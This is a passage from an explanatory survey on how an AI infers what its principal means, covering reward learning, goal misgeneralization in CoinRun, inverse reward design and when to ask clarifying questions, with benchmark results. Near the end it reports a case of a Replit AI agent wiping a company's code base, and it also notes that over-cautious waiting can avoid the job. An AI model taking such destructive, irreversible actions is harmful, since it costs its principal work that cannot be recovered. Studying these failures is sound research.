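| The same comparisons without mistakes | The scale of the rewards, and in some environments more |

Mistakes make comparisons more informative because their frequency shows how much more a person values one option than another. Suppose a principal always chooses clearing all the blocks over clearing half, and clearing half over clearing none. These choices don't reveal whether they would rather have half cleared for certain or toss a coin between all and none, so an AI choosing between a safe plan and a risky one would have to guess. If the principal sometimes made mistakes, the AI could work out the answer from how often they made them in each comparison.

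But this works only if people's mistakes follow the formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that the usual formula is wrong about what people compare. Suppose every step costs 1 point until a walker reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both clips cost 2 points, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent. Knox and colleagues instead base preferences on *regret*, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible play:

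regret = best total from the start − (points in the clip + best total from the end)

The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. With the same formula applied to regret, people would prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

The model of how people choose also affects what the AI can learn. If the clips are the same length, adding 2 points to every step doesn't change the choices the usual model predicts. But a step that lost 1 point now earns 1, so the best plan is never to reach the goal. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the same best plans as the true one, which rules out errors like this. In a grid game, the regret model also predicted people's choices better, and the behaviour learned from it suited their interests better. The regret model assumes that people can recognise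 good play, which is less likely when they don't know the task well.

### From one room to the next

The results in the table apply when the AI learns and uses a reward function in the same environment. Suppose the first room contains only red round blocks and blue square ones. "Tidy the red" and "tidy the round" lead to identical behaviour there, so the AI can't distinguish them however long it watches the principal in this room, but the difference doesn't matter there either.

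The second room contains one block of each combination of colour and shape. The AI earns 1 point for each block it correctly puts away and loses 1 for each block it puts away but should have left.

| Plan in the second room | Points if the principal meant red | Points if the principal meant round |
|---|---|---|
| Put away both red blocks | 2 | 0 |
| Put away both round blocks | 0 | 2 |
| Put away only the red round block | 1 | 1 |

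In the second room, the plan depends on which of the two reward functions is used, so a single demonstration there could reveal more than a thousand demonstrations in the first room.

An inferred reward function can be wrong in a new room even if the room contains no new combinations. Suppose the principal throws blocks at a box in the first room and half go in. A reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss averages half a point per throw. So does a reward of −9 for a hit and 10 for a miss, and the principal's behaviour in that room fits both. If the second room has a wider box that every throw hits, a throw is worth 1 point under the first function and −9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when an action's chances of different outcomes have changed, then for any average reward you choose, some reward function that fits the old evidence gives the action that average.

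The proof allows the value of a hit to depend on how the block got there. An AI can rule out the stranger function if it assumes a block in the box has the same value either way and also sees the principal place blocks in the box by hand.

### Acting on every reward that fits

If no more evidence is available, the AI has to act on what it has. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the plan x whose worst loss is smallest:

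minimise over x: the maximum of loss(R, x) over every R that fits

In the second room, the loss is how far a plan falls short of the best one. Putting away both red blocks loses nothing if the principal meant red and 2 points if they meant round. Putting away only the red round block loses 1 point either way, so this method chooses it, even though it isn't the best plan under either reward function.

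Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with Alice, a simulated person with preferences about objects on a road. After six pieces of feedback, a program had to estimate how strongly she preferred one way of driving to another. The true figure was 0.39, but the reward functions that fit her feedback gave values from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary one of these functions could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The range also includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which way of driving Alice preferred.

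The method ignores how probable each reward function is. If the AI were 95% sure that the principal meant red, putting away both red blocks would lose only 0.1 points on average, but the method would still choose the plan that loses 1 point. The method makes more sense when the AI has no reliable probabilities, or when the worst outcome would be serious.

### CoinRun

The same ambiguity can mislead an AI that learns by trial and error from the correct reward. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on levels where the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

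When the researchers moved the coin, the character generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles competently but appeared to pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as *goal misgeneralization*. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for agents to find it elsewhere.

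Even "go right" oversimplifies what the networks learned, because two parts of each network had learned different substitutes for the coin. The part that estimated future reward gave its highest estimates beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had usually been. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the part that chose actions moved the character straight through it in all 114 cases where the character reached it.

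In another of their experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it had learned to seek the goal's colour rather than its shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version and found a different explanation. The agents received images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow objects appear in both the red and green channels. Given a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line, apparently because they had learned to look for the goal in the green channel. Changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting state and the training levels, could change an agent's preference.

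The researchers' candidates were "colour" and "shape", but many agents seem to have learned neither as humans understand them. Anyone who considered only those two would have misread the agents, just as an AI with an incomplete list of candidates can misread its principal.

Researchers later looked for ways to recover the intended goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI to build two reward functions that fitted the training levels of the game *CoinRun*. A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture for each.

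| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent pursuing the average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| Agent told which picture was right | 71.70% |

The person supplied only one bit of information, but the agent also needed unlabelled experience of the new levels. It explored 50 of them before building its two reward functions and then trained further on levels of the new kind, while the ordinary agent did neither. The result is encouraging but covers one game.

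In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few levels that separate the intended goal from a wrong one may not be enough. Suppose each level is worth at most 1 point, a fraction α of the levels separate the two goals, and training accepts any agent within ε of the best average score. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most α on average, so it can pass whenever α ≤ ε. They suggest having a second program choose the training levels by searching for those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the intended goal, those are the levels that separate the two goals.

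They tested the idea in three maze games. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the goals. In the third, 1% was enough. In a game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner, every version of the new method worked at 1%. But in a more complex game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged the best possible score. The method also needs a way to find or create levels that separate the goals, and a reliable reward for the agent in those levels, and an AI that has only its principal's past behaviour has neither.

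More recently, researchers have tried to predict an agent's goal and behaviour from how it was trained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from more than 100 training procedures on over 250 new environments each.

### Written rewards as evidence

People sometimes write down a reward function themselves. They usually have particular situations in mind and forget others, so it is risky to follow the function literally everywhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written function as evidence about the true one. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

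P(written | true) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training by following the written function)

Here β measures how carefully the designer chose.

Suppose the principal is thinking of the first room and writes "1 point for each red block put away, minus 1 for any other". Writing "round" instead would have produced the same behaviour in that room. The principal was therefore equally likely to write "red" whichever they meant, and the AI is still unsure which it was when it enters the second room. An AI that took the written function literally would be certain they meant "red".

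*Inverse Reward Design* tests this on maps called Lavaland. In one experiment, the written function gives 1 point for reaching a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but the designer forgot about lava. A robot that follows the function literally may walk into lava, since the function doesn't specify how bad lava is. If the robot instead treats the function as evidence and plans cautiously, it goes around the lava because lava could be very bad.

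Because of this caution, the formula leaves out evidence from the principal's wording. A principal who wrote "red" was probably thinking about colour, even if "round" would have worked equally well in the first room. An AI could include this evidence by treating the wording as a choice too, as pragmatic models of language do.

A second written function can also narrow the possibilities. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate function for each environment. The method then combines these functions, assuming that each depends only on the true reward and its own environment. If the principal also writes "red" for the second room, following that function there earns 2 points if they meant red and 0 if they meant round. With β = 1 and only these two functions to choose from, the probability of "red" rises from 50% to 88%.

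### Instructions and descriptions

Most people would rather say what they want in ordinary language than write a reward function. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of message. An *instruction* names an action, such as "take the spotted red mushroom". A *description* gives the value of a feature, such as "spotted is +1". An instruction works well in the current situation, but a listener who takes it literally learns nothing from it about a patch of mushrooms that lacks the one named.

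In their model, the speaker chooses a message by how much it will help over H decisions:

usefulness = (1/H) × reward now + (1 − 1/H) × expected reward later

With H = 1, only the present decision counts. With H = 4, later decisions get three quarters of the weight, and descriptions become more useful.

In one experiment, people guided tourists who would visit one, two or four mushroom patches. The guides were present only at the first patch. The 99 people who passed the attention checks sent 2,772 messages. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting more, as the model predicts.

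A literal listener would have earned an average of 0.79 points per choice in later patches. A pragmatic listener, which inferred both the speaker's reward function and how far ahead the speaker was thinking, would have earned 0.94. It would also have done better than listeners that assumed every speaker was thinking only of the present (0.83) or was always thinking four patches ahead (0.91). This fits Milli and Dragan's finding that a wrong assumption about whether someone is teaching can hurt performance.

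Pragmatic reading added an average of 0.42 points on the 1,203 instructions but lost 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions. From an instruction to take a mushroom, the listener could infer which features would make it worth taking and then look for them elsewhere. In descriptions, people almost always gave the true value, but the listener assumed they would exaggerate to influence choices, so it inferred that "spotted is +1" might mean that spots were worth +2. The best policy in this experiment would have been to read instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally, which would have raised the average gain from 0.15 to 0.18.

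### What the person understood

An AI can also misjudge someone's values if it misjudges what they know. Rane and colleagues imagine someone who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross a busy street. An observer who assumes that the person knows about bike lanes might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them. The observer should also consider that the person may not have noticed the lane, and infer their knowledge and values together, as in the maze experiments described earlier.

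How costly the mistake can be depends on how far ahead people plan. Rane and colleagues compare the behaviour an AI would learn with and without allowing for a misunderstanding, and show that the difference in reward is at most

(γ / (1 − γ)²) × largest reward × size of the misunderstanding

The last term measures how far the person's beliefs about what actions do differ from the truth. The first factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

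In the maze experiments, judgements about values correlated with people's at 0.97 for the program that inferred both and 0.76 for the program that inferred values alone. With only four scenarios, these correlations are weak evidence on their own. In the scenario that misled the values-only program, 70% of people still identified the preferred goal.

The researchers told the successful program exactly what the walker might have misunderstood. On a real street, a person might not know many things, and the AI would first have to come up with the right one.

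### Values or mistakes

People also procrastinate, follow habits and make careless errors, so an AI might try to learn someone's values and failings together by choosing the simplest combination that explains their behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that simplicity isn't enough to identify the right combination.

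Suppose the principal always puts red blocks away and leaves blue ones out. At least four explanations fit perfectly:

| What the principal wants | How the principal acts |
|---|---|
| Red blocks away and blue ones out | Always does what is best for that goal |
| Red blocks out and blue ones away | Always does what is worst for that goal |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |
| To perform exactly these actions | Always does what is best for that goal |

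These explanations are harder to distinguish than "red" and "round" because they predict the same behaviour in every room. An AI that believed the second explanation would do the opposite of what the principal wanted.

Favouring simpler explanations doesn't help, because the absurd ones are short. An explanation's simplicity is usually measured by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. The second explanation reverses the first one twice, which takes very little extra code. The third and fourth need a program that reproduces the principal's behaviour, plus a line or two. Any full account of the principal's real values and failings already reproduces that behaviour, so the absurd explanations are at most slightly longer than the true one, and could easily be shorter because real human failings are complicated.

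Skalse and Abate (2024) say in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these results show such absurd solutions always exist when a system that favours simplicity learns values and failings together from behaviour alone.

One reply is that a modest assumption can rule most of them out. If people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, the second explanation fails. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but argue that the assumption has to come from somewhere other than the observed behaviour.

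Another reply is to study people's failings separately. If the principal sorts well in a game with known rules, the AI has reason to think they also sort competently at home. Skalse and Abate report that one team tried learning people's failings and their values in separate steps in 2019 and had serious practical difficulties. They also cite a 2021 study in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors about what people wanted, but more accurate models reduced those errors, so an imperfect model of human failings can still be useful.

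The principal could also say, "I wanted the red ones put away." Strictly, the argument still applies, because speech is behaviour too, and someone who wanted the red ones left out but always said the opposite of what they wanted would say the same thing. But people understand each other by assuming that most speech is sincere, and a language model trained on human writing has probably learned to do the same, so the most absurd explanations are a small practical worry for it.

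Cases are harder when people disagree about what counts as a failing. If a principal puts off the smallest blocks until tomorrow every day, they may be procrastinating, or they may not care about small blocks. Assuming that people are mostly competent and sincere doesn't settle which is true, and the principal may not know.

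## Deciding whether to act, offer alternatives or ask

An AI that is unsure what its principal meant can act on its best guess, ask, present several answers, or look for an action that would be acceptable whichever interpretation is right. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how bad a mistake would be and how much trouble a question would cause.

### When a question is worth its cost

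Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, gave language models a building game called Build What I Mean. A model earns 10 points for the structure the speaker had in mind, loses 10 for any other, and pays 5 to ask a question. If its best guess has probability p of being right, then

value of acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If an answer guarantees success, asking is worth 10 − 5 = 5 points. The model should therefore ask whenever p is below 75%.

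The same payoffs can apply to the block example. After two red round examples drawn from the category, "red and round" had a probability of 64%, "red" and "round" 16% each, and "any block" 4%. Acting on "red and round" is worth 2.8 points on average, less than the 5 points for asking which rule the principal meant.

Many answers settle only part of the matter. *Value of Information*, a 2026 paper on communication between people and AI agents, gives a more general rule, which decision theorists have used since the 1960s. *Value of Information* (2026) defines the net value of a question as

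average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now − cost of the question

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts when no question has a positive net value. With the payoffs above, a question with a 5-point penalty is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points.

A question is worthless if the AI would do the same thing whatever the answer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can change what the AI is authorised to do. An AI that is 99% sure its principal wants a folder deleted may still need to ask, because it needs permission as well as information.

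People seem to follow a similar rule. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) bases its account on *expected regret*, how far the best available action falls short, on average, of what someone with full information could achieve. For the blocks, expected regret is 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 points, so a question that settles the rule is worth asking if asking it loses fewer than 7.2 points.

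In one experiment, about 120 people imagined following an instruction, such as fetching a pot from a kitchen cabinet, and rated how likely they were to ask or simply act. They were much more inclined to ask when there were two cabinets instead of one, but adding a third made no difference. This pattern would arise if people ask once their uncertainty passes a threshold and two cabinets are enough to pass it. Participants were also somewhat more inclined to ask when a mistake would be expensive, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

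### Choosing the question

Suppose the AI can ask only whether a particular block belongs to the category. If each candidate determines the answer, and the answer is "yes" with probability y, the information gained is

−y log₂ y − (1 − y) log₂(1 − y) bits

A red square fits both "red" and "any block", so y is 20% and asking about it gains 0.72 bits. A blue square fits only "any block", so y is 4% and asking about it gains 0.24 bits.

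In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) have a language model write out candidate solutions, then pick the question whose answer should narrow them down most. This resolved ambiguity better than having the model reason only about which question to ask.

Information gain ranks questions, but it doesn't show whether any of them is worth asking. The table lists the most points an AI should give up to ask each question if it earns 10 points for choosing the right rule and loses 10 for choosing a wrong one.

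| Question | Information gained | Chance of then choosing the right rule | Most it is worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 64% | |
| Does a blue square belong? | 0.24 bits | 68% | 0.8 points |
| Does a red square belong? | 0.72 bits | 80% | 3.2 points |
| Do a red square and a blue round block belong? | 1.44 bits | 100% | 7.2 points |
| Which of these four rules did you mean? | 1.44 bits | 100% | 7.2 points |

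If every question deducts 5 points, it is worth asking about the rules but not about a single block. If each question about a block deducts 3.4 points, asking one isn't worth the deduction, but asking two is. An AI that looks only one question ahead would therefore guess instead of asking.

Choosing questions by information gain can also lead the AI to ask a useless one. Suppose the only block left to sort is a blue square. Asking about a red square gains 0.72 bits, but even a "yes" leaves only a 20% chance that the blue square belongs, so the AI would leave it out either way. Asking about the blue square gains a third as much information but settles whether it belongs. The AI is already 96% sure that it doesn't, though, so it should leave the square out without asking.

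*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that scores questions by how much they should improve the result. A language model proposes several things the user might have meant and gives each a weight. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how well it could act after each answer, and asks a question only if it expects a better result than from acting immediately. The method looks only one question ahead, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

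In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. On ambiguous factual questions, two methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR in correctness, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Language models simulated the users in both tests, and real people may answer less helpfully.

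REVOIR also allows for users who correct mistakes without being asked. If the principal will notice and fix a wrong sort, and each correction loses k points, acting first is worth 10 − (1 − p)k points, where p is the chance that the first sort is right. When p is 64%, acting first is better than asking a 5-point question as long as a correction loses less than about 14 points. In tests with a small Llama model where simulated users could correct answers, REVOIR was the only method compared that needed fewer questions and corrections in total.

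### Questions near a learned boundary

All these calculations cover only the candidates on the list. In Arbital's hypothetical example, a tank classifier had only brightness on its list, so patches of medium brightness were the most informative queries it could show its user. Repeating those queries never revealed that the user meant tanks.

The same could happen with blocks of many sizes. An AI that had learned "large" might ask about medium-sized blocks to find the cut-off. If the principal meant "red" and the medium blocks were all blue, every answer would be "bin B". The AI would then conclude that only very large blocks belong in A, because it would treat correct answers based on colour as evidence about size.

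Arbital suggests asking the user which category they meant, either by describing the difference in words or, if that is easier, by generating pictures that distinguish the possibilities. The AI could ask, "Did you put that block in A because it's large, because it's red or because it's round?" This question covers three candidates at once and lets the user add another by replying, "None of those, I'm keeping the ones without scratches," which they couldn't do with a yes or no about a single block.

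The AI can describe rival categories only if it has noticed them, so it still has to search for candidates. Descriptions can also be vague, and a principal may agree to "the red ones" without thinking about a block that is half red. The AI can reduce this risk by showing, next to each description, an item that the candidate categories classify differently, so that the principal sees what the choice would change.

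### Letting a model interview the user

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of questioning in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about which articles they liked, when stealing bread was acceptable or which email addresses a website should accept, then predicted their judgements on new cases. The 388 participants included people who instead wrote a description of their preferences or labelled examples.

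GPT-4 interviewed people by inventing cases for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open-ended questions. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's own written descriptions in all three subjects, although the result for stealing bread wasn't statistically reliable. For articles, the interviews also worked better than having people label examples from a fixed collection, and open-ended questions helped most. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

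One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, written descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information about the person. Li and colleagues say this could be noise, but people may also have described rules that they didn't apply. Concrete cases can reveal where stated rules differ from applied ones, so an AI shouldn't treat a rule as settled just because the principal stated it.

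### Models that notice doubt but don't ask well

Models rarely ask clarifying questions without being told to. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) measured how models respond to ambiguous questions, including ones they correctly label as ambiguous when asked. They typically answered more than 95% of the time, and 80% to 95% of responses gave an answer without a clarifying question. Claude models asked most often.

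Build What I Mean tests whether models direct their questions to the right speaker. Two speakers give instructions for stacking coloured blocks and sometimes leave out a colour or a number. One, Pragmatic Pia, leaves out a detail only when it matches the structure just built. If she asks for three red blocks and then "a yellow stack", the stack should be three high. The other, Literal Lisa, omits details just as often, but the natural inference is right for only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions. Each speaker also gives 8 complete instructions. After each attempt, the model finds out whether it was right.

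A model that had learned this difference would never ask Pia for the missing detail, since inferring it always earns 10 points. With Lisa, inferring it loses 3.3 points on average and asking earns 5, so the model should ask every time.

In a first experiment, models couldn't ask questions but rated their confidence from 1 to 4. When instructions were incomplete, all three models rated their confidence lower for Lisa than for Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. When instructions were complete, their ratings were the same for both speakers. So their lower confidence with Lisa was a response to what she left out.

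In the second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy and the number of questions.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures right | Approximate points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% | 225 |

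A model that knew both speakers' habits from the start and made no building errors would score 340. GPT-5.1 had distinguished the speakers best in its ratings, but it asked either of them almost nothing. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction, regardless of the speaker, and lost so many points for asking that it scored lower than GPT-5.1. Gemini also got one structure in seven wrong, so asking didn't guarantee success, contrary to the simple rule's assumption.

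At the end of the first experiment, all the models correctly wrote that Pia was easier to follow than Lisa, but they also wrote that Lisa left out details more often, which was false. A model that makes this mistake has no basis for treating the same omission differently depending on who made it.

People adjusted their questions more than the models did. Participants who asked questions did so on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, even though nobody answered their questions. This comparison leaves out the half of participants who never asked a question. The instructions were also short and artificial, and the penalty for asking was fixed. In a pilot with no penalty, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction, which suggests that they can recognise missing details but don't weigh the penalty well.

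### Finding out which task someone wants

Missing details are easier to ask about when the rest of the request is clear. Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested much vaguer requests in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*. A POMDP is a model of decision-making when part of the situation is hidden, in this case what the user wants. A simulated user who wants a toy excavator for a small child might begin with "I need something to keep him busy".

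The researchers tested 14 models on shopping, professional work and computer tasks. Each model could talk with the user until it decided to start the task. After every turn, it also ranked 15 possible tasks (the intended one and 14 similar ones) in a separate thread that didn't affect the conversation. A random guess would be right 7% of the time.

With the vaguest requests, the models on average ranked the intended task first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in computer tasks. The best results were 54%, 40% and 61%. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% in shopping when the researchers told them what to buy, so lack of skill at the task can't explain the shopping results.

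Committing too early was part of the problem. GPT-5.4 started the task after about one or two turns in every field and identified the intended product only 13% of the time. Longer conversations weren't enough on their own. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, averaged six to nine turns and still identified only 16% of products.

People scored higher than the models, at 48%, when 50 of them took the assistant's role in a shopping test. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 22% to 32% above, because the test covered only five products and began with more concrete requests. On the same products, the median model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9%. The gap between people and GLM-5.1 is small compared with the uncertainty in the results. Scores also varied greatly by product. Half of the models found the right dog treats every time, but only one ever found the right travel mug.

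A follow-up test showed that people's advantage came from the questions they asked. When the models read the conversations that people had held and then made their own rankings, their median score rose to 49.5%, and eight of them did better than the people who had asked the questions. The models could therefore work out what the user wanted when they had good answers to work from.

Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest available setting, so the scores may understate what the models could do. More reasoning may not fix the problem, though. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications when reasoning effort was set above low, and its answers improved little and unevenly. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to refine its answer to the question it had assumed.

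Training Qwen3.5-9B on shopping helped somewhat. Dai and colleagues either had it imitate example conversations or used reinforcement learning, which rewarded ranking the intended product highly and slightly penalized each turn.

| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended product ranked first | 15.2% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| Wrong and confident | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
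| Wrong and uncertain | 32.0% | 49.5% | 57.5% |

Both methods did more to reduce unjustified confidence than to find the right product. That is still useful, because an AI can ask again or choose a safer action when its confidence is low. On the five products from the human study, the trained versions scored 22.5% and 27.5%, compared with 48% for people. The researchers trained only this one small model on one kind of task.

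### Giving several answers

Sometimes the AI can answer every version of a question at once. In another experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. The bar had either four or eight drinks, half of them cocktails and half soft drinks. When the customer was equally likely to want either kind, people tended to list all the drinks if there were four and ask what the customer wanted if there were eight.

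*AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) applies the same idea to questions about photographs. It generally recommends listing the answers when there are two or three and asking what the person meant when there are many. If a picture shows two baseball players and someone asks "What is this player doing right now?", a model should describe both. If a room contains many pieces of furniture and someone asks about the shape of "this furniture", the model should ask which piece they mean.

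Models usually gave one answer, whether the case called for a list of answers or a question. GPT-5 chose the recommended response less than 1% of the time. When the prompt described the options, it listed the answers in 11% of the cases that called for a list and asked a question in 5% of the cases that called for one. A small model that Jang and Kim trained for this task did so in 82% and 86% of those cases, respectively. People don't fully agree on the right response. In a check with 50 pictures of each kind, the majority's choice matched the recommended response in 32. People disagreed most when there were three or four plausible answers.

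A list of answers should show which reading of the question each answer belongs to. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives an example in which the answers are "Greater Moravia", "The early Polish state" and "The Holy Roman Empire". Without labels, the user can't tell which one answers the question they meant.

For the blocks, the AI could show the principal four pictures to choose from, each of a sort labelled with the rule that produces it. This works because pictures take little effort to make and don't commit anyone to a sort. Doing the same for all 64 sorts that fitted the first two placements would be tiresome. The AI also can't offer alternatives this way when it has to act in the world, since it can't both delete a file and keep it.

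### Acting cautiously while unsure

An AI can often make progress without knowing which category the principal meant. When "large", "red" and "large and red" all fitted three placements, the small blue round block belonged in B under every candidate, so the AI could put it there and leave only the uncertain blocks for later. If no choice suits every candidate perfectly, the AI can pick the one whose worst possible outcome is least bad, as it did when it didn't know whether the principal meant red or round and put away only the red round block.

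*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) provides a theory of how an AI should act when it will learn its true reward function later but can't learn anything about it before then. The AI should choose actions that score well on average over the possible reward functions, counting what it will still be able to achieve once it knows the true one. Moving disputed blocks to a spare tray scores well on this measure, but gluing them into two towers doesn't.

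The AI can also look for the answer itself. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot told to find the barrel with hazardous contents. The robot doesn't know which barrel that is or what the hazard might be, so it lifts tarpaulins and reads the signs underneath. Inspecting the surroundings can't reveal a preference that the principal has never expressed or recorded.

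Caution fails when waiting is harmful, or when every option closes off something the principal might want. It can also become a way of avoiding the job. Leaving six of the eight blocks in the spare tray, for example, doesn't help the principal much.

### When questions fail

Too many questions wear people out. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested models on ambiguous factual questions, database requests and requests for charts. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each made roughly one wrong assumption per conversation. Telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it noticed ambiguity cut its wrong assumptions from 0.95 to 0.45 per conversation. But it then repeated itself about once per conversation and asked many more questions unrelated to what the user cared about.

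The researchers then wrote a prompt based on these mistakes. Depending on the test, the share of conversations without a wrong assumption, a repeated question or an irrelevant question rose from 20–36% to 32–45%. Most conversations still contained at least one of these mistakes. The users were simulated and never lost patience.

The cost of a question also depends on who else is waiting for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study one person who oversees several AI agents and can answer at most one question at a time. An agent can search old records before asking, but each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there. If the records contain it with probability r, and a search finds it with probability s when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

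r s (1 − s)ᵏ / (1 − r + r(1 − s)ᵏ)

If r is 60% and s is 50%, the first search succeeds 30% of the time, the second 21% and the third 14%, so at some point it makes sense to stop searching and ask.

An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because it can carry on while it waits. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. But when several agents need the same person's attention, no method that ranks each agent separately can always put their questions in the best order. In simulations with three or four tasks, a method that estimated how much pairs of tasks would delay each other reduced penalties by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules.

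Timing matters for a single agent too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people work and how long they take to recover. An answer is usually most useful to the AI before it starts the part of its task that depends on that answer. For example, a question about colour is much less useful after the AI has sorted and packed all the blocks.

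Some principals can't give a settled answer because they are still finding out what they like. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a LessWrong post, describes a model of such people in which an AI tries to learn their preferences from their behaviour. With the payoffs from the building game, asking which of the four rules the principal meant beats guessing only if the answer matches what they would endorse at least 89% of the time. Below that, if the principal can easily change the result, the AI does better to sort the blocks by its best guess. Seeing the sorted blocks may also help the principal decide.

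This advice is dangerous when an action can't be undone. If a mistake costs L points instead of 10, and a 5-point question guarantees success, acting without asking makes sense only if

p > (L + 5) / (L + 10)

The threshold is 75% when L is 10, 95.5% when L is 100 and 99.5% when L is 1,000. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which an AI agent from the software company Replit wiped a company's code base. For actions like that, even asking may not be enough. If L is 1,000 and the principal's answers are right 99% of the time, asking and then acting on the answer loses 5.1 points on average, while doing nothing loses none. The AI would do better to make a backup first, because a mistake would then lose much less than 1,000 points.

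## Training a model to recover what was meant

Prompts can get a model to list candidate categories or ask a question, but the effect often depends on the prompt's wording. Developers can instead *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each method needs different information about what people meant.

| Training method | What the trainers have to supply |
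|---|---|
| Practice on ambiguous tasks | Tasks whose intended rule they know |
| Rewards for listing interpretations | Every valid answer to each ambiguous request |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the lesson the model should not learn |
| Ratings of finished work | Somebody's judgement of each result |
| Searching the model for what it knows | Questions with two opposite answers, but no labels |

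### Practice on ambiguous tasks

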